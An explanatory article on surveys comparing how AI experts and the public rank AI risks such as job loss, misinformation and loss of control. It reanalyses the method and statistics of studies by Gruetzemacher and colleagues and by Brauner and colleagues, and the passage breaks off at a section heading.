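# How experts and the public rank the risks of AI

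## What it means to compare two rankings of risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) could put people out of work, fill the news with convincing falsehoods, make mass surveillance cheap, or act in ways that people can no longer direct or stop, which researchers call loss of control. People disagree about which of these dangers matters most. In the 2020s, several research groups have studied this disagreement by giving the same list of AI risks, called risk items, to people who work on AI and to members of the general public. Respondents rate the items or choose among them, and the researchers compare the two groups' answers.

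Using one list means that experts and the public answer the same questions. If the two groups answer different questionnaires, a difference in the results may come from the wording, the scale or the choice of items, and there is no way to tell which. A shared list also shows where the groups disagree. They may agree about nine items and disagree strongly about the tenth, which a single question about whether AI is dangerous would not reveal.

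### The hazard studies of the 1970s

The method comes from research on nuclear power, pesticides and other hazards. In the 1970s regulators wanted to know how much risk a society would accept from a technology. The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed inferring the answer from economic data, which show what risks people already accept in return for what benefits. A group of psychologists in Oregon preferred to ask people directly. In *Rating the risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) argued that laws and policies could be ineffective, or even counterproductive, if their makers did not understand how people think about risk. The psychologists' technique, in which people rate many hazards on the same numerical scales, became known as the psychometric approach.

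*Rating the Risks* describes a study in which respondents judged the risk of dying, across US society as a whole, from each of 30 activities and technologies, including motor vehicles, handguns, surgery, X-rays, swimming, vaccinations and spray cans. Respondents first ranked the items from least to most risky. They then gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 12 meant 1.2 times as risky as that item and a 200 meant 20 times as risky. The researchers urged respondents to cross-check and adjust the numbers until they believed the numbers were right.

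Three small lay groups and a panel of 15 people with professional expertise did the task. The lay groups were members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), university students, and members of the Active Club (an association of business and professional people who do community service). The lay groups agreed on a good deal, such as the high risk of motorcycles and the low risk of home appliances. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power riskiest, while the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts judged nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing much less risky than the lay groups did, and electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays more risky.

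To find out what the scores were based on, the researchers collected technical estimates of annual deaths, which they could find for 25 of the 30 hazards. The experts' average scores had a correlation of 0.92 with these estimates, where 1 is a perfect match, and the researchers concluded that experts took risk to mean yearly deaths. For the lay groups, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.62, so their judgments depended partly on expected deaths and partly on something else.

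Lay risk scores also partly reflected the potential for disaster. The researchers asked people to estimate the deaths from each hazard in an average year, and then how many times higher the toll would be in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter implied at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a US government assessment of the time, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it happening in the coming year. Fear of catastrophe could therefore explain most or all of the mismatch between nuclear power's lay risk score and its death toll. It explained much less about the other hazards, for which disasters played only a small role.

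The researchers also had all four groups rate every hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people take on the risk voluntarily, how familiar it is and how much dread it arouses. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of the scale on every undesirable quality. People saw its risks as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and catastrophic. Ratings of dread and of the chance that a mishap would kill, combined with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' risk scores.

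Yet the experts rated the qualities of each risk much as everyone else did. They too saw nuclear power as dreaded and involuntary, but they left those qualities out when they rated its risk. The two groups therefore disagreed partly about what the word "risk" covers, which is different from disagreeing about how many people a reactor will kill. *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a chapter in a book from the US National Academies, makes the general point that experts and non-experts can disagree about the significance of a risk even when the facts are not in dispute. The early findings need some caution because Rowe and Wright (2001) object, in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, that research of this kind has methodological weaknesses and often compares groups that differ in more than expertise.

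### Level gap and rank gap

Two groups that score the same list of risks can differ in how high they rate the risks overall (a level gap) or in how they order them (a rank gap). Either gap can occur without the other. The invented scores below show one panel of experts and two possible publics rating five AI risks from 0 to 10, with each risk's rank in brackets.

| Risk item | Experts | Public A | Public B |
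|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 7 (1st) | 9 (1st) | 5 (3rd) |
| Surveillance | 6 (2nd) | 8 (2nd) | 4 (4th) |
| Job loss | 5 (3rd) | 7 (3rd) | 7 (1st) |
| Loss of control | 4 (4th) | 6 (4th) | 6 (2nd) |
| Biased decisions | 3 (5th) | 5 (5th) | 3 (5th) |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Public A scores every item two points above the experts and keeps their order. Public B has the same average as the experts and a different order. The usual measure of agreement in order is Spearman's rank correlation:

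ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The formula squares each difference and adds up the squares. The coefficient is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

For Public A every d is 0, so Σd² is 0 and ρ = 1. The level gap of two points leaves no trace in the coefficient. For Public B, false information and surveillance each fall two places, job loss and loss of control each rise two, and biased decisions stays where it was. Σd² is therefore 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 16, and

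ρ = 1 − (6 × 16) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2.

The orders are close to unrelated, although a comparison of averages would have found no difference at all.

Experts rate job loss a 5, and both publics rate it a 7. A headline that the public worries more than experts about jobs would be true in either case, but the two cases point to different policies. Public A has the experts' priorities and might want more done about every risk on the list. Public B might be content with the total effort but want some of it moved from false information to employment. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the whole list.

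The coefficient ignores the distance between items, so two items a tenth of a point apart count as fully ordered, and a little sampling error can swap them. It also gives every place in the ranking equal weight. Two rankings of five items that differ only in the order of the top two have a ρ of 0.9, and so do two that differ only in the order of the bottom two, though only the first difference changes the top priority. Short lists produce high values by chance more often than long ones do. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, and five of those orders give a ρ of 0.9 or more against any fixed ranking, so a random order has about a 4% chance of scoring that high. When items tie, the short formula is not exact, and the usual remedy is to give tied items the average of the places they occupy and compute an ordinary correlation on the ranks.

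Level gaps have a different weakness, which is that respondents may use the numbers differently. In the 1979 study, each respondent gave a 10 to the item he or she thought least risky, so a higher score meant only that a hazard seemed riskier relative to that item. The experts gave 26 of the 30 hazards higher scores than the lay groups did, but they also spread their numbers over a much wider range, so their higher scores don't necessarily show greater alarm. A fixed scale with the same end points for everyone removes this problem, but comparing levels still assumes that an engineer and a shop assistant mean the same thing by a 7.

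### Concern, likelihood and impact

Surveys of AI risk measure at least three things that are often called risk. Concern is how worried respondents say they are. Perceived likelihood is how probable they think an event is within a stated period. Perceived impact is how much harm they think the event would do if it happened.

One person with consistent views can have a different top risk by likelihood, by impact and by expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by impact. Suppose someone puts the chance of widespread false information from AI in the next ten years at 90% and its harm at 2 out of 10, the chance of mass job loss at 60% and its harm at 5, and the chance of loss of control at 10% and its harm at 10. False information ranks first by likelihood, loss of control by impact, and job loss by expected harm, with a score of 3.0 compared with 1.8 for false information and 1.0 for loss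 of control.

A ranking by concern need not match any of these orders. The hazard studies suggest that concern may also reflect dread, unfamiliarity and lack of consent, which neither a probability nor a harm score measures. So if experts are asked how likely each risk is and the public is asked how worried they are, the two rankings could differ even if both groups held the same beliefs. Some studies avoid this by asking both groups for several judgments on every item. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), for example, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked separately about the likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value of each AI scenario.

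Even estimates of likelihood can depend on how the question is worded. In an experiment, Fischhoff and a colleague asked one group how many of every 100,000 people who catch influenza die of it, and the average answer was 393. They told another group that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many die. The average answer was 4,800, or 6 in every 100,000. Both groups were estimating the same death rate, but their average answers differed by a factor of more than 60.

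### Rating, ticking and naming

The format of the question also affects which risk ranks highest. Respondents may rate every risk, select the ones that worry them from a list, or name their main worry in their own words.

In *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, Lau and Kennedy (2019) compared two answer formats in an experiment with 4,581 American adults for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation. Half ticked the misfortunes that applied on a list, such as losing a home to foreclosure, and the other half answered yes or no to each one. The share reporting each misfortune was on average about 8 percentage points higher with the yes-or-no format. For instance, 63% said that they or a close relative had lost a job and struggled to find another, against 51% with the list. The order of the items hardly changed, so in the terms used above, the change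 of format created a level gap but almost no rank gap within a single population.

That is reassuring if only the order matters, but the items were events that either had happened or had not. An earlier Pew experiment used descriptions of character instead. When people judged each statement separately, 78% said that honor and duty were their core values, compared with 44% when people ticked statements on a list, and the statement fell from second place to fourth. Lau and Kennedy note that vague attitudes seem more open to such effects than concrete experiences. Worry about AI is an attitude, so its order may be less stable than the order of job losses and foreclosures. In the character experiment, people who ticked the list also chose whichever statement came first about 14 points more often than whichever came last, while those who judged each statement separately showed no such preference.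 Shuffling the list for each respondent spreads this effect evenly over the items but doesn't remove it.

Free text changes the order more, because respondents have to think of the items themselves. After the 2008 US presidential election, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 58% of voters who heard a list of five issues chose the economy as the one that had mattered most to them. Among those who answered in their own words, only 35% named the economy, and 43% gave an answer that was not on the list. Earlier questions also affect free-text answers, since people tend to mention whatever the survey has just raised.

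The same effect can occur in AI surveys. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that, among US adults who rated the risks of AI as high in 2025, 27% gave the erosion of human abilities and connections as their main reason. New Space Economy (2025) reports that 9% named job loss. Respondents answered in their own words, so a low share means that few people thought of that risk first. Many more might say they are very worried about jobs if asked directly.

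Whoever writes the list also decides how finely to divide it and what to leave off. In 1978 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each one caused. When the diagram left out several major causes, the share that people gave to "all other problems" should have risen about sixfold, but it only doubled. When the diagram split one group of causes into two branches, people attributed about 30% more of the failures to that group. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as bad at noticing the missing causes as everyone else. This fits the wider argument in *Perceived risk* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1981) that both experts and lay people show biases when they judge risk. Two AI questionnaires may therefore produce different rankings from the same people, even experts,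 if one has a single item for "crime" and the other has separate items for scams, hacking and faked voices.

The name given to an item also affects how people rank it. In a January 2002 Pew poll, 34% of Americans said President Bush should prioritize foreign policy over domestic policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", the share rose to 52%.

### Who counts as an AI expert

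A polling organisation can draw a random sample of the public because every adult is a member of the public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* used a nationally representative panel of randomly selected adults for its public survey. No similar register of AI experts exists, so each research team has to write its own definition of an expert.

The "experts" in these comparisons may be published researchers or second-year students. Pew Research Center surveyed people in the United States whose work or research relates to AI and who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. There were 1,013 of them, according to the news report *Americans see lots of reasons to worry about AI, Pew survey finds*, and Pew cautions that the results represent only the experts who responded. Brauner and colleagues surveyed 119 academics.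 They also cite a 2020 study by Crockett and colleagues that used computer science students to represent people with above-average knowledge of AI.

These definitions all select for knowledge of how AI works, but the risk items also cover other subjects. The number of jobs that AI will destroy depends on wages, firms and labour law as well as on the software, and the damage from false information depends on what people believe and pass on. A researcher who designs image classifiers may have no more professional knowledge of either subject than a well-read member of the public. The hazard studies had the same problem. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, describe the original 15 experts as a heterogeneous group, and few people, if any, would have professional knowledge of nuclear power, mountain climbing and spray cans.

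Slovic and his colleagues could compare their experts' scores with counts or estimates of deaths. Many AI risks have no such record, and loss of control may never have one in time to be useful. The expert ranking then has no independent check, and it depends on which experts are asked. Machine learning researchers and labour economists could each fairly claim expertise on AI and jobs, but they might place job loss at opposite ends of the list. If the public ranked job loss first, the gap between the public and expert rankings could be large or small, depending on which panel was chosen.

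## Eighteen large-scale risks rated by machine learning authors and US voters

Many governments and companies rank hazards with a risk matrix, a grid that plots how likely each hazard is against how much harm it would do. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) collected the ratings needed to draw one matrix for AI experts and another for American voters. Its survey probably comes closer than any other to comparing the two groups' matrices directly.

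For the expert group, the researchers emailed 8,000 machine learning authors around the world in October 2023, and 118 completed the survey. For the public, they surveyed 396 registered US voters and weighted the answers so that underrepresented groups counted for more. Both groups rated 18 scenarios in seven classes, ranging from misinformation and systemic bias to the collapse of civilisation. For each scenario, respondents used two sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how likely it was over "a decade or two" and how much impact it would have.

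Both groups therefore rated the perceived likelihood and perceived impact of every item separately, rather than giving a single score for concern. The time period was vague, however. An event with a 3% chance of happening each year has a 26% chance of happening within ten years and a 46% chance within twenty. Two people who agreed about such an event could set their sliders 20 points apart if one was thinking of ten years and the other of twenty. This affects the comparison only if experts and voters tended to interpret the time period differently.

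### How much higher the voters' ratings were

Voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than the experts did. In the researchers' statistical models, the coefficient (β) for being a voter was 0.306 for likelihood and 0.649 for impact. Converting these coefficients to points on the slider requires knowing how each model connects its predictors to the ratings.

The researchers used beta regression, which suits data that lie between two fixed limits, and fitted it with brms, a package for the statistical language R. According to R Documentation's *Special Family Functions for brms Models*, beta regression in brms uses the logit as its default link function:

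logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the rating divided by 100, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. An answer on a user forum, *Understanding parameters of beta family in brms*, confirms that brms reports estimates before converting them back to the original scale. A coefficient of β therefore adds β to the logit, which multiplies the odds by e^β. The multiplier is 1.36 for likelihood and 1.91 for impact.

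If the experts rate an item's likelihood at 50% on average, their odds are 1 and the voters' odds are 1.36, so the voters' rating is 1.36 / 2.36, or about 58%. The same calculation for impact gives 1.91 / 2.91, or about 66%. The difference is smaller near the ends of the scale.

| Experts' rating | Voters' rating if the item is likelihood | Voters' rating if the item is impact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 18 |
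| 30 | 37 | 45 |
| 50 | 58 | 66 |
| 70 | 76 | 82 |
| 90 | 92 | 95 |

These figures are approximate. The method recommended in the forum answer is to convert each of the many estimates the software generates and then average the results, which can give slightly different figures.

In the middle of the scale, experts' and voters' ratings differ by about 8 points for likelihood and 16 for impact. The impact gap is harder to interpret. Unlike a 60% chance, an impact rating of 60 has no meaning outside the survey, so some of the 16 points could come from the two groups using the scale differently.

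The list also contained only AI risks, so we can't tell from it whether voters were especially worried about AI or gave high ratings to dangers in general. An earlier poll by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, included other dangers. The organisation's *Appendix C* gives the American public's average ratings of 15 global risks. The average likelihoods all fell between 45% and 69%. Natural disasters were rated most likely, while harmful consequences of AI and of synthetic biology tied for least likely, at 45%. AI also had the second-lowest impact score, just above failure to address climate change.

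Polls from 2023 had similar results. Rethink Priorities, a research group where three of Gruetzemacher's co-authors work, polled 2,444 US adults in April and found that they worried little about AI in daily life and that few picked it as a likely cause of human extinction. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), which draws on about 28 surveys from that year, reports that Americans were more concerned about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and that fewer than 1% named AI as the most important political issue. So American voters could rate AI risks higher than experts did and still rank AI low among the dangers they worried about.

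### Which risks stood out

Machine learning authors and US voters both judged existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse, to be less likely than the other classes of risk but more harmful. The two groups differed on misuse, meaning harm that people do deliberately with AI, and on how likely the existential scenarios were. The gap between their ratings therefore varied across risks, which can change the order of the risks as well as how high each is rated.

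The main results concern whole classes and the overall difference between the groups. The ratings of individual items are in supplementary charts and a public dataset. The 18 items are split into seven classes, so at least one class has no more than two, and the wording of a single scenario can noticeably change a class average.

A full ranking of 18 items would also be unreliable with samples of this size. Suppose that experts' ratings of each item have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that the ratings of any two items have a correlation of 0.5. With 118 experts, the difference between two items' averages would then have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. If the 18 averages covered a range of 50 points, neighbouring items would be only about 3 points apart on average. Many of them could swap places if the researchers surveyed another 118 authors.

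If voters rated every risk higher than experts did by exactly the two coefficients, both groups would rank the risks in the same order for likelihood and in the same order for impact. They could still rank them differently for expected harm, which combines the two sliders. The table below shows this with invented expert ratings and the voter ratings that the coefficients imply.

| Item | Experts: likelihood, impact | Experts: expected harm | Voters: likelihood, impact | Voters: expected harm |
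|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophe | 20, 90 | 18.0 (1st) | 25, 95 | 24.0 (2nd) |
| Common harm | 50, 35 | 17.5 (2nd) | 58, 51 | 29.2 (1st) |

Expected harm here is the likelihood rating times the impact rating, divided by 100 and calculated before rounding. The catastrophe's impact rating is already near the top of the scale and can rise only 5 points, while the common harm's rises by 16. So if one group gives higher likelihood and impact ratings than the other, the two groups can rank the events differently on the matrix, even if they agree about which is likelier and which is worse.

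Because the impact scale has a fixed maximum, expected harm is also a poor guide to existential risks. A respondent might give extinction 100 and a deep recession 50, but few people would say that two deep recessions are as bad as extinction. If the respondent puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of recession at 60%, recession has three times the expected harm on the slider's scale. If harm were measured in deaths, extinction would have far greater expected harm. Both groups rated existential risks as the most harmful class, but the sliders can't measure how much more harmful they considered them.

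Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that policy should balance its effort across all the classes, whether the harms are near or distant.

### Pace and oversight

Voters wanted slower AI development than the experts did. Both groups preferred international oversight of AI's risks to management by national governments or companies.

The voters' preference on pace fits other polls. AI Impacts found that most Americans in 2023 preferred slowing AI progress to speeding it up, and that most supported a pause on some kinds of AI development but opposed a ban. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported in October that nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that the technology was safe. These figures may overstate support for slower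 development, because "slow, heavily regulated" combines two policies, and someone who wants strict rules and fast progress has no good way to answer.

The agreement between authors and voters on oversight is less clear than it looks, because the two groups could be giving the same answer to different questions. To a US voter, national oversight means oversight by the US government. To a machine learning author in Portugal or Chile, it may mean oversight by a regulator with little power over the largest AI companies, most of which are abroad. That author would then have a practical reason, which an American doesn't share, to prefer an international body.

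The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll offered more kinds of institution. Adults' top three choices to decide how advanced AI develops were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, followed by technology companies. Two of the top three are scientific bodies, so some of the support for international oversight may be support for scientists. The 2023 survey can't separate the two if its respondents chose only among levels of government and companies.

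### The two samples

About 1.5% of the authors who received a recruitment email completed the survey. This low rate partly reflects a quota, because recipients were told that the survey would close once a fixed number of people had responded. Some of the other 98.5% may have been willing to take part but arrived too late.

A quota doesn't make the 118 authors representative, however, because it favours people who open their email promptly and are interested enough in the subject to start at once. If those people were unusually worried about AI, the experts' averages are too high and the real gap in average ratings between experts and voters is larger. If they were mostly irritated by talk of catastrophe and wanted to register their disagreement, the real gap is smaller. Comparing early and late respondents would be only a weak check, because the survey closed before the slowest could answer.

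The voter sample is larger, but the weights reduce its value. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance of an estimate. A standard approximation is:

design effect = nΣw² / (Σw)²

where n is the number of respondents and w is each respondent's weight. If everyone has the same weight, the design effect is 1. Here it was 2.8, so the 396 voters carry about as much information as 396 / 2.8, or 141, equally weighted ones. For a question that splits voters evenly, the margin of error rises from about 5 percentage points to 8. A design effect that large also means that the weights varied a great deal, and some voters' opinions counted several times as much as others'.

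The authors came from many countries, while the voters all came from the United States, so the gap in the level of their ratings could reflect nationality as well as expertise. If people in some of the authors' countries are less worried about technology than Americans are, experts recruited there would give lower ratings even if expertise had no effect. Pew Research Center avoided this problem by comparing US adults with experts who live or work in the United States. Surveying the public in the authors' countries would also have addressed it, but would have been expensive.

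### The sliders

Every slider started at zero, and a slider's starting point can affect answers. GreenBook (2013), a market research trade publication, describes an experiment in which the sliders started at the bottom of the scale for a third of respondents, in the middle for another third, and at the top for the rest. After about 500 people had finished, the answers showed a pervasive bias related to the starting point across 14 questions. Liu and Conrad note in *Where Should I Start?* that the effect of a slider's default position is not well understood, and that designers may choose the midpoint because they assume it is unbiased.

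Starting the sliders at zero probably lowers ratings, but using sliders at all may raise them. YouGov, a polling company, describes earlier research in which people who typed a number tended to think only about the low end of the scale, while people who used a slider also considered the high end. Authors and voters used the same sliders, so an effect that was equal for everyone would change both averages and leave most of the gap in place. However, sliders probably affect people more when they are unsure of their answer. If the voters were less sure than the authors, starting at zero would have lowered the voters' ratings more and hidden part of the gap.

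Careless answers could have the opposite effect. Suppose attentive voters put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, as the experts do, but one voter in ten drags every slider to the middle. The voters' average becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14%. The reported coefficient implies that voters answer 13% where experts answer 10%, so a small minority of careless voters could produce a gap of that size for a rare event. They would have much less effect on items that attentive people put near 50. The difference over the likelihood of existential risks is therefore less reliable than a similar difference over a common harm.

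Zeros also complicate the analysis. A respondent who believes an event is impossible and one who never touches the slider both leave it at zero. An ordinary beta distribution covers only values strictly between 0 and 1, so analysts have to shift the zeros slightly or treat them separately. R Documentation lists models for data with many zeros, in which one part estimates the chance of a zero and another describes the remaining answers. Coefficients from the second part describe differences only among people who moved the slider.

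### Where job loss went

The questionnaire had no separate item for job loss, which came under "economic instability". That phrase can also suggest a market crash, rising prices or a banking failure. A voter who expects AI to eliminate millions of jobs while markets stay calm has to decide whether that counts as instability. A machine learning author who has read about trading algorithms may give the item a high rating without thinking about employment.

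Even a perfect ranking of the 18 items would therefore not show where either group ranks job loss. Job loss could be voters' greatest fear, and the item that includes it could still fall in the middle of the list if they thought the other kinds of economic instability were unlikely.

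## Seventy-one AI scenarios rated by academics and the German public

Brauner and colleagues, communication researchers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, asked academic AI experts and German adults to judge 71 statements about AI in ten years' time. One statement is that AI "destroys many jobs". The researchers posted a preprint in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025. The peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in April 2026. The revised preprint lists both groups' average answers for every statement, so readers can reconstruct the two rankings.

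The statements, which the researchers call micro-scenarios, came from expert workshops and earlier studies, and they cover the economy, law, science, politics, religion and education. Some describe dangers, such as AI determining warfare, while others describe hopes ("improves our health") or curiosities ("is humorous"). A ranking of all 71 by risk therefore has threats at the top and benefits at the bottom, whereas the list of 18 that Gruetzemacher's team used contained only risks.

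Each respondent rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on six-point scales for how likely the scenario was within ten years, how risky it was for the respondent personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true. A fifth scale covered harm to society, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because the answers closely matched those on personal risk. They converted the ratings to a range from −100 to +100. After they removed incomplete and careless responses, 119 experts and 1,100 members of the public remained.

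| Average over all scenarios | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. Their risk ratings were 15.4 points lower on average, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. The researchers' test of the difference gave F = 26.7. With two groups, the square root of F (about 5.2) is the difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error is about 3 points and the margin of error is about 6.

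Risk ratings varied more within each group than between the two groups. The same figures imply that individuals' average risk ratings had a standard deviation of about 31 points, twice the gap between experts and the public. If those averages follow a bell curve, about three in ten members of the public see AI as less risky than the average expert does.

### Where the gap in risk ratings comes from

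The gap almost disappears for the ten scenarios that the public rated riskiest, where risk ratings averaged 61.5 among the public and 59.8 among the experts. The experts rated 17 of the 71 scenarios riskier than the public did, including criminal misuse, AI-written news and AI that determines warfare.

More than half of the overall gap comes from the 18 scenarios, a quarter of the list, that experts gave a risk rating below zero. The experts' average rating for these was −21, while the public's was +14. Picking scenarios by their low expert ratings slightly exaggerates their share of the gap. Many of them sound harmless or welcome. For AI that "explains its decisions", the experts' risk rating was −50.8 and the public's was 11.3. For AI that "creates many jobs", the ratings were −21.3 and 29.0.

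New jobs do not seem like a personal danger, so some respondents may have been rating their general distrust of AI, or their disbelief that it will create those jobs. The public rated only three scenarios below zero: humorous AI, valuable AI art, and AI as a conversation partner in elderly care. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, describes the public's answers as staying close to a baseline of generalised concern.

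The public's average risk ratings vary less across the 71 scenarios than the experts' do, with a standard deviation of 19 points compared with 31. Small samples inflate the experts' figure, but removing the estimated sampling error only lowers it to about 28. The two groups rate the worst dangers at about the same level, but the public is much less willing to call any scenario safe. The public therefore sees 15 points more risk in AI overall without being 15 points more afraid of surveillance or crime.

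### The two risk orders

Sorting the item table by perceived risk gives a ranking for each group. The table below shows the experts' top eight scenarios and several others.

| In ten years, AI … | Experts' risk rating | Public's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 77.8 (1st) | 68.4 (1st) |
| knows everything about me | 74.4 (2nd) | 60.8 (6th) |
| determines warfare | 72.0 (3rd) | 66.4 (3rd) |
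| independently writes news | 70.2 (4th) | 50.3 (14th) |
| controls what messages we receive | 65.0 (5th) | 56.4 (9th) |
| supervises our private life | 64.7 (6th) | 67.1 (2nd) |
| prefers certain groups of people | 62.3 (7th) | 38.2 (tied 35th) |
| supervises our behavior in public | 61.5 (8th) | 45.8 (23rd) |
| makes political decisions | 54.7 (13th) | 62.8 (5th) |
| destroys many jobs | 46.4 (16th) | 48.7 (18th) |
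| can no longer be controlled by humans | 43.9 (18th) | 57.2 (8th) |
| administers justice in legal matters | 39.5 (21st) | 64.6 (4th) |
| destroys humanity | 30.7 (23rd) | 42.3 (28th) |

Across all 71 scenarios, Spearman's rank correlation between the academics' and the public's risk rankings is about 0.80. Part of that agreement comes from easy comparisons, since almost anyone would call AI in warfare riskier than AI that tells jokes. Among the 20 scenarios the public rated riskiest, the correlation is only 0.57.

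The scenarios that the public ranks higher than the experts do mostly give AI authority or superhuman powers. The public ranks AI that administers justice 17 places higher, AI that "decides about our death" 21 places higher, and AI that is more intelligent than humans 25 places higher. The scenarios that the experts rank higher more often concern information, bias and social division. Petrova reports that an exploratory analysis in the published article found two main clusters, one of supportive systems and one of autonomous, dominant ones. Both groups recognised the clusters, but the public was quicker to treat the autonomous systems as a severe threat.

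The public was much warier of medical AI when it had authority over treatment. They gave AI that "carries out medical diagnoses" a risk rating of 20.9 and a benefit rating of 32.3, their highest for any scenario. They gave AI that "decides on medical treatments" a risk rating of 45.9 and a benefit rating of only 5.8. The experts rated the two scenarios similarly, with risk ratings of 4.9 and 12.8 and benefit ratings of 54.3 and 55.1.

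Job loss has nearly the same rank and risk rating in both groups, but experts and the public disagree about whether it would be bad. The public's value rating was −33.5 and the experts' was +2.9. Experts also thought AI was somewhat more likely to destroy many jobs (56.5 compared with 45.7). They may have been less negative about job loss because they expected AI to create new work too. They rated the likelihood that AI "creates many jobs" at 16.0, while the public rated it at −30.5.

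### About 25 experts per scenario

Showing each person only 15 scenarios kept the survey short, with a median completion time of under ten minutes. It also left few expert ratings of each scenario:

119 × 15 / 71 ≈ 25

The experts' risk ratings had a standard deviation of 63.1 points, so the margin of error for a scenario's average is about

1.96 × 63.1 / √25 ≈ 25 points.

If the 63.1 includes differences between scenarios as well as between people, the margin is nearer 22. One expert who moved from one end of the scale to the other would change the experts' average by 8 points. The public gave about 232 ratings per scenario, so its margin is about 7.

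The true value behind the experts' rating of 43.9 for loss of control could therefore be anywhere from about 19 to 69. If the other scenarios' ratings stayed the same, loss of control could rank anywhere from 5th to 37th. Job loss could rank from 4th to 36th for the experts. Even the public's ranks are uncertain in the middle of the list, where ten scenarios fall within about four points of one another, and job loss could rank from 10th to 29th.

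The difference between the two groups' ratings of a single scenario has a margin of error of about 26 points. The risk ratings differ by 25 points for AI in the courts and by 24 for AI favouring certain groups, so neither of these striking differences in rank is reliable. The difference also falls within the margin for all 17 scenarios that experts rated riskier than the public did, but it exceeds the margin for 22 scenarios that the public rated riskier.

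With 71 comparisons, chance alone would push three or four differences past the margin. A stricter threshold that allows for this is about 45 points. Five scenarios exceed it, and the public saw more risk than the academics in all of them: AI helping people have better relationships, explaining its decisions, creating many jobs, flying airplanes and driving cars. The two groups differed by 36 points in how they value job loss, which exceeds the ordinary margin of about 25 but would not pass a similarly strict test.

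Sampling error also makes the two rankings look less alike than they are. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two sets of ratings' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation between scenarios that isn't sampling error. It is roughly 0.85 for the experts and 0.96 for the public, so the corrected correlation is

0.80 / √(0.85 × 0.96) ≈ 0.89.

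The broad similarity of the orders is therefore more trustworthy than any particular disagreement within them.

*Mapping acceptance* (Brauner, 2024), a paper on the method, recommends at least 100 participants per topic. With 71 scenarios and each expert rating 15, that would have taken about 473 experts, more than the 450 or so whom the team contacted. If the same 119 experts had each rated 15 scenarios from a shorter list of 18, every scenario would have had about 99 ratings.

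### What respondents meant by risk

On the risk scale, respondents rated the danger to themselves personally. A tenured professor and a call centre worker who both expect AI to eliminate millions of jobs could therefore rate job loss differently, with the professor giving it a low rating and the worker a high one.

Many respondents seem to have ignored the word "personally", however. Experts rated the risk of AI that "destroys many jobs" at 46.4, but the risk of AI that "threatens my professional future" at −13.3. The public's ratings were 48.7 and 15.1. Both groups apparently had other people's jobs in mind when they rated the first statement. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the German sample, reports a correlation of 0.928 between the scales for personal risk and social harm, so using the social scale would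 probably have changed the public's order little.

A bigger problem is that some respondents seem to have mixed likelihood into their risk ratings. Both groups rated the destruction of humanity less risky than AI that "reduces our need for interpersonal relationships", although no personal risk, taken literally, could exceed extinction. The experts also rated extinction the least likely scenario, at −76.0, which may be why they rated its risk so low.

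The value scale should have avoided this, because respondents were told to assume that the scenario came true. Experts gave extinction a value rating of −80.8, while the public gave it only −43.4, almost exactly the same as its rating for AI that administers justice. Some members of the public may have refused to take the premise seriously, or answered without much thought. According to the preprint's text, the public was more negative than the experts about AI destroying humanity, dividing society and seeing humans as a threat, but in its item table the experts are more negative about all three.

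The likelihood ratings give clearer evidence about catastrophe. The public put loss of control at 18.1, on the likely side of the scale, while the experts put it at −24.2. The public put the destruction of humanity at −19.8, and the experts put it at −76.0. Both differences are well beyond the margin of error for likelihood, about 28 points. They are also consistent with the earlier survey, in which machine learning authors and US voters disagreed about how likely the existential scenarios were.

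### How each group trades risk against benefit

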